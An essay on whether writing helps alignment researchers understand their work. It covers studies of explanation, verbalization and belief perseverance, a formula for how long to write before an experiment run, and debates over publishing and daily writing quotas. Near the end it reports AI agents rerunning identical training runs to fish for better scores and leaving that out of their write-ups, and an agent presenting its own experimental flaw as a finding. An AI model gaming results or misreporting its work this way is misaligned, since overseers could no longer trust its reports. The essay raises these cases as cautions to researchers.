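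This fits Karnofsky's experience of changing sides mid-draft better than it fits Whitesides's outlines, which contain almost no prose. A researcher can use both, writing a loose draft to find out what they think and an outline to check the evidence for it.

The weakness of these experiments is that they measured how well people felt they understood something, and nobody checked those ratings against an answer. People rated their understanding lower after writing about zips, and some of Galbraith's students rated theirs higher after writing essays. Both sets of ratings could be accurate. But explaining a zip soon exposes a step the writer can't fill in, which writing an opinion essay may never do. So when a researcher finishes a conceptual draft and feels that everything has become clearer, these experiments don't show that the feeling is accurate.

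### Thinking aloud and explaining

Much of what people write in a log just records what they are thinking. Psychologists have studied the spoken version of this for decades to find out whether asking people to think aloud changes how well they think.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best covered 94 studies that compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* reports that simply voicing one's current thoughts made no difference to performance on average, while instructions to give more, such as explanations, improved it. The correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was about −0.03. However, Bisra cites a study in which thinking aloud helped older adults with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people complete a visual pattern.

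If writing works like speech here, merely typing hypotheses and ideas into his log didn't improve Rahtz's thinking, though it did let him reread them a week later. An entry is most likely to help straight away if the writer has to explain something, such as why subtracting one video frame from the next should improve training so much.

### Puzzles that need a sudden insight

Putting thoughts into words can also interfere with thinking. Most of the evidence comes from insight problems, where the obvious approach doesn't lead to the answer. For example, a ship's porthole is 4 metres above the waterline and the tide rises 1 metre an hour. When does the water reach the porthole? It never does, because the ship rises with the tide.

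Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, recruited 86 University of Pittsburgh students for their first experiment and gave them six such problems, with six minutes of working time for each. After two minutes, they interrupted everyone for a minute and a half. Some students wrote down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%. From the reported statistics, the difference is about half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the benefit in Bisra's meta-analysis but in the other direction.

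A second experiment, with 123 students, added an uninterrupted group to test whether the crossword had helped by giving people a break. This group solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers, which suggests that writing hurt their performance.

But much of the gap between the groups appeared before the writing. In the first experiment, they were already 6.4 percentage points apart at the two-minute mark, out of a final gap of 10.2. Schooler and colleagues had told the students what they would have to do, and they suggest that people who expected to report their strategies began putting them into words early. The early gap alone wasn't statistically significant, so the writers may just have been slightly worse at puzzles. If the first explanation is right, expecting to keep a closely watched log could make a researcher somewhat worse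 at solving problems, even before writing anything in it.

One problem in the second experiment was about a pyramid. The researchers later found that a few students had written the correct answer in their notes without recognising it.

In two further experiments, students talked while they worked. Talking made them do worse on insight problems but not on problems that people can solve by ordinary steps. In the last experiment, which had 83 participants, the talkers did 35 percentage points worse on insight problems and differed by less than 2 points on the others. Some students also got a hint that they might be stuck and should try another approach. Among the students who got the hint, talking lowered performance on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues think the hint made people search their memories for a trick that wasn't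 there, and that this kind of search is hard to put into words.

Later researchers haven't agreed on whether the effect is real. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, pointed out that at least two of the three insight problems in the talking experiments were spatial, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. Talking might just be a bad way to think about shapes. They gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial ordinary and verbal ordinary, and had half the students think aloud. Talkers did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. They did worse about equally often on insight problems (9 of 16) and ordinary ones (8 of 16). Gilhooly and colleagues also cite two studies by other researchers, with 52 and 110 participants, in which thinking aloud had no effect on insight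 problems.

*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 students, in four groups of 30, each had ten minutes to solve one problem. On insight problems, 57% of the students who worked in silence succeeded, compared with 13% of those who talked as they worked. On ordinary problems, 30% of the silent students succeeded, compared with 80% of those who talked.

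This doesn't answer Gilhooly and colleagues' objection. The insight problem was highly spatial: move one line in a drawing so that a deer looks in another direction. The ordinary problem was to replace letters with digits in a sum. Macchi and colleagues also asked the talkers to explain their procedure, and the 2011 meta-analysis found that asking for explanations is what changes performance. They used one problem of each kind to keep the comparison clean, but this leaves open whether the result applies to insight problems in general or only to the deer problem.

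The safest conclusion is that words suit some problems better than others. For a question about how directions in a network's activations overlap, it makes sense to draw the directions first and write the paragraph afterwards. There is also no harm in finishing a train of thought before logging it. A research problem lasts months rather than six minutes, so a researcher who loses an insight has plenty of chances to recover it.

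In another experiment that Schooler and colleagues describe, people tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who only gave ratings agreed quite well with professional tasters, but those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences showed little agreement. Schooler and a colleague concluded that writing made people rely on the qualities they could name. A senior researcher's hunch that a project is dull may likewise rest on more than they can put in a memo. The memo is still worth writing, but it seems wise to record the hunch before the reasons.

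### Explanations that outlive their evidence

The most worrying experiment for anyone who writes to think comes from *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980). Stanford students read case studies of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to questions that offered a risky and a cautious option. For some students the successful man was the risk-taker, and for others he was the cautious one. The students then wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found between risk-taking and success.

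The researchers then told most of the students that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had received the opposite story, and that the researchers themselves didn't know the true relationship. Finally, they asked all the students what they personally believed. One measure was how much more often the students expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option than unsuccessful ones, on five new questions.

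| What the students had explained | Not told the evidence was false | Told it was false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-takers make better firefighters | 41.8 points more often | 31.7 points more often |
| Cautious people make better firefighters | 10.9 points less often | 5.5 points less often |

Before the truth came out, the two stories had pushed beliefs 52.7 points apart. Afterwards they were still 37.2 points apart, so about 70% of the effect remained after the beliefs had lost all their supporting evidence. Ten students who saw no story said 19.4 points more often. The groups were small, with 20 students in each cell of the right-hand column and 10 in each cell of the left.

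Everyone in that experiment who was given a story to explain wrote an explanation, so it can't show that writing made the belief persist. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked only some of the students to explain, and they concluded that explaining was partly responsible. They reasoned that an explanation no longer depends on the data that prompted it. Once you've worked out that bold people act fast in a burning building, this still seems true after you learn that the bold firefighter was invented.

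Suppose the chatbot team had written a page explaining why test-style wording causes refusals while its count was still 31. The team could quickly correct the count to 22, but the page's author would still find the explanation convincing.

Trying to explain how a zip works lowered people's confidence, while explaining why daring firefighters do well helped that belief persist, perhaps because the second explanation comes more easily. Few people can make up a mechanism for a zip, but anyone can explain why daring firefighters do well, and could just as easily explain why they do badly. Many arguments about what future AI systems will want are more like the firefighter explanations. In a follow-up published in 1982, Anderson found that having people explain how the opposite relationship could be true made the belief less persistent. This is the best experimental support for Karnofsky's habit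 of switching sides, and a reason to switch soon after starting the first draft rather than a month later.

### Writing with a language model

If some of the benefit comes from the effort of explaining, a writer who lets a model do the explaining might lose it. The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). In it, 54 people, mostly from universities around Boston, wrote short essays while caps recorded electrical activity from their scalps. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The recordings showed the strongest connections between brain regions in people who wrote unaided and the weakest in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

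Headlines about damaged brains went far beyond these findings. Weaker connections during a task may only mean that the task was easier, and it isn't surprising that people failed to quote text a model mostly wrote. The study didn't test whether people understood their topic. Only 18 participants returned for the fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers switched conditions, so the claims about lasting effects depend on nine people in each group. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

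A 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, is more informative about understanding, although it involved code instead of prose. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the rest 67%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so this pattern could have another cause.

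A quiz straight after the task is a narrow measure of understanding, and researchers may not need to understand every library they use, but they do need to understand their own argument. A researcher who asks a model to criticize a draft still has to explain the argument, while one who asks the model to write the draft may skip the explaining that would have revealed a gap.

### From students to alignment researchers

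Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, the tasks mostly took minutes or hours, and the experimenters generally knew the right answer. Alignment researchers are in a fairly similar position when they learn settled material from a paper, such as how sparse autoencoders work. Explaining each step in writing will probably help them about as much as it helped Bisra's undergraduates, for whom the average effect was 0.61.

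The tasks in these experiments are very different from deciding whether a safety argument holds. A pupil who writes a confused paragraph about fractions has a textbook and a teacher to correct it, but a researcher who writes one about deceptive models may have neither. Writing could then strengthen the researcher's belief, as in the firefighter experiment, without teaching them anything. Researchers might also gain less than students because they already explain things to themselves without a prompt, or more because their problems have more steps to lose track of. None of these experiments measured whether writing made a researcher's conclusions more accurate.

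### A trial that would test the claim

The simplest way to test whether writing improves understanding is to give researchers folders from small alignment projects that look finished, each containing prompts, raw outputs, code, charts and a claim. The organisers would plant several faults in each folder, such as a script that counts the answer "B" as a refusal, or a comparison missing one of its four cells.

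Each participant would get an hour per folder. For half the folders, chosen at random, they would spend 30 minutes of that hour writing out the argument for the claim. For the rest, they could use the whole hour to read outputs, run code and make calculations, but not to write prose. They would then have five minutes to list faults, choose the next experiment and give a probability that the claim is true. Graders who don't know which folders involved writing would count the planted faults on each list.

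Equal time across conditions is essential, because much of the school evidence comes from studies that didn't control for time. In a third condition, people would explain the argument aloud to a colleague, which would show whether writing adds anything beyond explaining. In a fourth, a model would write the argument and the participant would edit it.

The trial could also repeat the firefighter test. After the participants give their probabilities, the organisers would reveal that one data file is invented and ask for the probabilities again. If people who wrote an argument change their probabilities less than people who didn't, writing has a drawback that counting faults wouldn't reveal. Some participants could also write the case against the claim, to see whether that removes the drawback.

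To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual significance threshold, a trial with two separate groups needs roughly 16/d² people in each. For the effect size of 0.30 that Graham and colleagues found, that is about 175 per group, or 350 altogether. If each person works both with and without writing, and scores under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the total falls to about 90. Recruiting 90 researchers for a day would be expensive but possible.

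Conceptual research is harder to test because nobody can plant a fault in a question that has no known answer. The organisers could use proposals with a known counterexample, such as the ones ARC's breaker defeated, and recruit people who haven't read about them. This would test whether writing helps people find known flaws, but not whether it helps them find new ones.

A one-day experiment with folders also can't test a research log, whose benefits are supposed to appear over months. A training programme could instead randomly assign whole projects to either a detailed log or only the automatic record, then count repeated runs and check how many results another team can reproduce. With 40 projects, it could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, three times the average in the school experiments. That might still be enough to detect a benefit as large as the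 one Demski reported from his index cards, which he thought had at least doubled his productivity.

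## How to tell when writing has replaced research

Writing can improve someone's experiments and still take more time than it saves. An hour of writing before a run is worthwhile only if it prevents more than an hour of failed runs, which depends a lot on how long a run takes.

### How long to write before a run

Suppose each run takes time t and has a probability p of being uninformative, perhaps because of a bug or because every explanation predicted the same result. The researcher keeps going until a run teaches them something. That takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average, so the expected time is

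t/(1 − p)

Now suppose they write for time w before each run, which lowers the probability of an uninformative run to q. Each attempt takes longer, but they need fewer attempts, and the expected time becomes

(t + w)/(1 − q)

Writing pays when this is less than t/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − q and then subtracting t gives

w < t(1 − q)/(1 − p) − t = t(p − q)/(1 − p)

If writing cuts the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the limit on writing time is 0.2/0.4, or half the length of a run. That is five hours for a ten-hour run but two and a half minutes for a five-minute run, which is barely enough for the researcher to write down what they expect.

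The limit is a break-even point, so it is a poor target. With ten-hour runs, the expected time is 25 hours whether you do no writing or write for five hours before each run. If one hour of writing before each run lowers the probability just as much, the expected time falls to 18 hours and 20 minutes.

The same reduction in failure rate justifies far more writing when nearly every run fails. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 justifies writing for up to the length of a run, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 justifies only an eighth of that. Rahtz switched to fewer runs and more thinking when most of his ten-hour runs were failing, which is when the formula justifies the most writing.

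Nobody has measured p and q for alignment research. Anyone with a log can estimate p by counting how many of their last 20 runs taught them nothing. Estimating q is harder. A researcher could toss a coin before each of the next 40 runs to decide whether to write first, but with so few runs, a real drop from 0.6 to 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from luck.

The formula assumes that runs fail independently, that researchers learn nothing from a failed run, and that they do nothing useful while waiting. Because of the last assumption, it overstates the time lost to writing. Someone who starts a run every evening can write for an hour in the afternoon without delaying anything. But researchers learn something from most failed runs, so the formula also overstates the value of writing.

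### When AI agents do the runs

An AI agent can run five versions of an experiment at once. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, one researcher interviewed compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car.

If each of the five versions independently has a 0.6 chance of being uninformative, the chance that all five are is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Writing once for the whole batch might lower each version's chance to 0.4, and the chance that all five are uninformative to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The limit on writing time for a ten-hour batch is then about 44 minutes instead of five hours.

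But five versions of one experiment rarely fail independently. If they all use the script that counts the answer "B" as a refusal, they all fail, and the limit goes back up to five hours. So when runs are quick, it makes sense to write less about each run and more about what they share, such as the question and the scoring method.

It may also be better to count the researcher's time than clock time. If an agent works on its own for six hours but needs five minutes of instructions and 25 minutes of checking, the run takes half an hour of the researcher's time, so the limit is 15 minutes.

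For big experiments, money may matter more than time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology. But when Stewart's organisation, Epoch AI, asked agents to invent a new way to train language models, it gave each one 3,000 hours on graphics processors, at a cost of thousands of dollars. If a run costs $2,000, the same formula allows up to $1,000 of writing, or ten hours at $100 an hour.

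### Quick experiments and confused questions

The 70% that Perez gives to getting ideas to work quickly in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* is the sum of his first two weights for collaborators:

| Quality | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Driving the direction of the project | 20% |
| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other things, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

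A collaborator does very well on speed if they discuss an idea with Perez one day and tell him the next day whether it worked.

Writing can still matter under the weights in the table. Perez uses them to rate people, not to divide up their week, and a log that helps someone find a bug counts towards the 25%. The weights apply only to highly experimental research on language models, excluding interpretability. For junior collaborators, he puts more weight on carrying out experiments, since he has often chosen the direction himself. Someone who copied these weights without a supervisor like Perez might have nobody working out what question to ask.

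Perez also loses less time when an idea fails, because he makes the first test very small. He starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to models in a chat window, then adds examples to the prompt, and trains a model only if he has to. He thinks testing ideas in the quickest way possible can provide at least ten times as much information per hour. The chatbot team could paste in 20 requests by hand before starting a run of 800. If this small test takes 20 minutes, the formula allows at most ten minutes of writing beforehand, and a sentence or two would probably be enough.

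Defenders of conceptual work answer that quick experiments on a confused question also waste time. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, Wentworth gives an example from his time as a data scientist at a startup that wanted more visitors to sign up. The company tested many changes to the sign-up process and occasionally found one that changed the click-through rate by about 10%. Then he noticed that the daily numbers varied in a way he couldn't explain. The cause was that the servers slowed down several times a day when traffic was heavy. A delay of 300 milliseconds cut click-throughs by 30%, and a delay of several seconds cut them by more than 80%.

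More tests of the same kind would probably not have uncovered this, however quickly the company ran them. Wentworth found it by going through the server's log files after a number puzzled him, not by drafting an argument. His example is a good reason to stop and investigate an oddity, but only a weak reason to write essays before collecting data.

Some people think that today's experiments can't answer the most important questions. One commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a post critical of abstract work on the nature of agents, would rather spend decades developing a way to study those questions than study what current methods can already reach. The commenter argues that problems we can study now reveal nothing about the dangers we can't yet see.

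The danger may lie in cases researchers can't check, but they can still test a theory on cases where they know the answer. For ARC's problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, they can ask the system about facts they have checked themselves. If a theory has gone through years of drafts without reaching even an easy test like that, its author has little reason to trust it on the hard cases.

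The advice to think first can also keep people from doing alignment research. In *Part 2*, a self-described rant about the culture of LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment writing appears, someone who had just started an alignment programme describes taking remarks there to mean that they should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. As a result, they did nothing, or only work "tangentially related" to the problem. They changed their mind after seeing how heavily alignment researchers relied on earlier work and experiments.

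They admit that they may have misread what other people meant. One reply argued that experiments are crucial but not always possible, and that switching to another problem doesn't solve the original one. This is true, but a beginner who can't make progress on the original problem is probably better off starting with a small experiment that has a definite answer than spending another month with a blank page.

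### Forum posts and academic papers

David Krueger, a machine learning academic, thinks much alignment research stays too private even when it is public. In *Publish or perish*, he recounts telling alignment researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or wanted to. Krueger suggested making their funding conditional on producing work that outsiders could follow. He also wondered, cynically, whether not publishing creates a "moat" that protects researchers from more skilled competitors.

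A commenter who divides their time between alignment and neuroscience objected that writing conference papers takes time away from other work. For some projects, they thought, getting into a conference would at least halve the amount of useful research and technical discussion. They also pointed out that academics oversell results and split them into too many papers, so publishing doesn't stop people from caring more about how their work looks than about making progress. A paper may also have hardly any readers. When the commenter has contacted authors about their papers, some have said that, apart from the referees, the commenter may be the only person outside the project who has read the paper in detail.

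Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that it is easy to believe you're making "actual progress" with work that reviewers would quickly demolish. The work might repeat something the writer hasn't heard of or not be fully thought through. Writing for reviewers makes this commenter think more clearly, though they agree it takes a lot of extra work. A former neuroscience researcher preferred forums because comments arrive much faster than peer review and everyone can read them.

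The claim about a moat is the least convincing part of Krueger's argument. One reply noted that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. The worry about duplicated or half-finished work is more serious, because people who share an author's reading list have probably missed the same papers.

A writer can deal with some of that without submitting to a conference. They can email the draft to one person in the field it borrows from and ask whether somebody has already done this. If so, the email has saved them months of work. But neither comments nor peer review adds an observation about an AI model unless someone collects one.

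### Warning signs and how to check them

A draft should have some chance of changing what its author does next. To check, the author can write down the next planned step before drafting, such as "run the control set on Thursday," and look at it again afterwards. A few drafts that change nothing are no cause for concern. If useful drafts change the plan a quarter of the time, five in a row will leave it unchanged 24% of the time. For ten in a row the chance is about 6%, so at that point the author should probably stop drafting and run the planned experiment.

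Sometimes a claim survives because no result could contradict it. Suppose someone on the chatbot team writes that the chatbot has "a subtle awareness of tests." The author can explain more refusals in tests as caution, fewer as the chatbot hiding its caution, and no change as awareness too subtle to show. A colleague can ask the author to name a result that would halve their confidence in the claim. There may be no such result for a claim about AI systems that don't exist yet, but the author should still be able to describe a counterexample, or an assumption that someone could test on a current model. Until they can, it seems unwise to base a year's work on the claim.

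Polishing is harder to judge, because it often feels like progress and sometimes is. The author can compare the evidence in today's draft with the evidence in a draft from a month ago, including cases they have checked by hand. They should also compare the claims, since trying to improve a sentence can show that it's false. If the evidence and claims haven't changed, more editing may help readers but is unlikely to teach the author much, and they should either publish the draft or go back to the data.

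The worst sign is that inconvenient results have disappeared from the write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear example from Epoch's experiment with training methods. The agents had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch compared their gains with those from a recent human invention that the agents hadn't seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the human gains, while Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

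Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. But its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

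Fishing like this can greatly inflate a result. If scores from identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the method does nothing. Most of the sentences in such a write-up can be accurate, so reading it closely won't reveal the problem. A reviewer needs to check it against the automatic record of runs, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

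### Thirty posts in thirty days

In November 2025, Inkhaven, a writing residency in Berkeley, California, required participants to write at least 500 words and publish a post every day, or leave. An AI safety PhD student who took part explained why in *Why I am writing 30 posts in 30 days*. The student had written 23 posts for a research newsletter in the previous three years, so 30 in a month would be about 47 times their usual rate. They had plenty of ideas from papers, conversations with language models and experiments that never went anywhere, but found it difficult to turn them into finished pieces.

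The student also expected AI agents to improve faster at coding and mathematics than at generating and criticising ideas. If that is right, clear and original writing becomes more valuable as code gets easier to produce. They thought many ideas were better as well-thought-out documents than as research papers, unless there was a reason to run the experiments soon. The student already felt more eager to do research when they wrote the post, but that was in the first few days of the residency, too early to tell whether the month would produce better research.

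The student quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that people who blog every day almost always get good or get somewhere. That may be true, but people who can keep it up probably had more to say, or found writing easier, in the first place. Alexander would also be less likely to notice someone who gave up after a week.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who coached at Inkhaven, makes a better case for quotas in the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to finish things. At least five or six people told him they had started testing tiny doses of LSD on themselves to prove him wrong, and he never heard from them again. He describes a scientific paper as a series of stages, from having the idea to getting it through a journal, and failure at any stage means there is no paper. In his example, a scientist with a 60% chance of completing each stage ends up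 with ten papers, while one with a 50% chance ends up with one.

He exaggerates the effect. With six stages, the first scientist would publish (0.6/0.5)⁶, or about three times, as many papers as the second, and it would take about 13 stages to reach ten times as many. But he is right that small differences multiply. A daily deadline could help a lot if someone keeps failing at the writing stage, though it won't help someone whose experiments don't work. Someone who writes up only half of their finished experiments could double their output by writing up all of them.

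A quota can also lead to more evidence. Gwern ran randomised experiments on himself partly to have something to write up, and he learned a lot of statistics that way. In alignment research, though, a daily quota favours work that can be finished in a day. On the first day, the student proposed a test of how chatbots keep users engaged. A proposal like that may be very useful, but running the test could take weeks, and the student had to write another post the next day.

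Three months later, a participant could count how many of their 30 posts led to an experiment, changed a plan or drew an objection they hadn't thought of. Even two or three might justify the month for someone who otherwise wouldn't have written. A research team could keep the deadline but require more of each post. For example, each member could post weekly and include either a result they didn't have a week earlier or a reason for dropping something they had planned.

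### When a language model writes the log or the draft

A language model can meet a writing quota in minutes. It can also keep a more complete log than most people, who get bored of recording commands and failed runs. But a researcher who leaves the writing to the model skips the explaining that might have exposed a gap in their thinking.

The Anthropic study is mostly about code, but the company's staff describe a similar loss. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. One person said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem but teach you how the system works. This happens much less now that "Claude can just get you to the problem right away."

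One consequence is what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". People need their skills to check Claude's work, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. Some engineers occasionally do a task themselves even when they know Claude could do it. Others weren't worried. One said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning, and a senior engineer thought junior colleagues were learning faster, although they asked questions less often.

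These impressions come from people who weren't anonymous, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were using older models. The study didn't test anyone's understanding, so it can't show which group was right, but it gives a plausible account of what a researcher might lose by handing over a log.

Suppose an agent had kept the chatbot team's log on the day of the 31 refusals. A good agent might have read the replies and pointed out that nine were just the letter "B." The team would then have had the right count, but the researcher wouldn't have seen any of the refusals, and might be slower to notice if the agent missed something next time.

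An agent can mistake a flaw in its own experiment for a finding. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including drafting short research articles. In another part of the test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, and that Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

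If 22% of runs returned nothing, and these blanks were counted as wrong and spread evenly across the questions, a model that would otherwise get 75% right would appear to get only about 59%. A person writing "22% of the runs returned nothing because…" might get stuck and open a few of those runs to find out why. A language model can complete that sentence fluently with or without evidence for the reason.

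This problem persists in newer models. Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own draft is a weak check.

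A draft that falls short of Epoch's high standard can still save time. Epoch already uses AI for basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. A model-written draft is safest when the researcher already understands the argument and needs to explain it clearly to other people. Otherwise, the researcher could keep believing the draft's explanations after the evidence for them is gone, as the students did with their own explanations of the firefighters. However, that experiment didn't test explanations people had only read.

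A researcher can find out how much they have understood by closing the model's draft and taking ten minutes to write down its main claim, the best evidence for it and a result that would change their mind. This is a better test than quoting from the text, which most of the ChatGPT users in the Kosmyna study couldn't do. If the researcher gets stuck, they should go back to the raw outputs before asking the model for another version.

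In a log, the agent can record the commands, settings and numbers, while the researcher adds a line before each run about what they expect and another afterwards about what surprised them. The researcher should write their prediction before the agent suggests an answer, or they may repeat the agent's guess. Spending a minute on the prediction is within the two-and-a-half-minute limit for a five-minute run, but that limit assumes the prediction cuts the chance of an uninformative run from 0.6 to 0.4.
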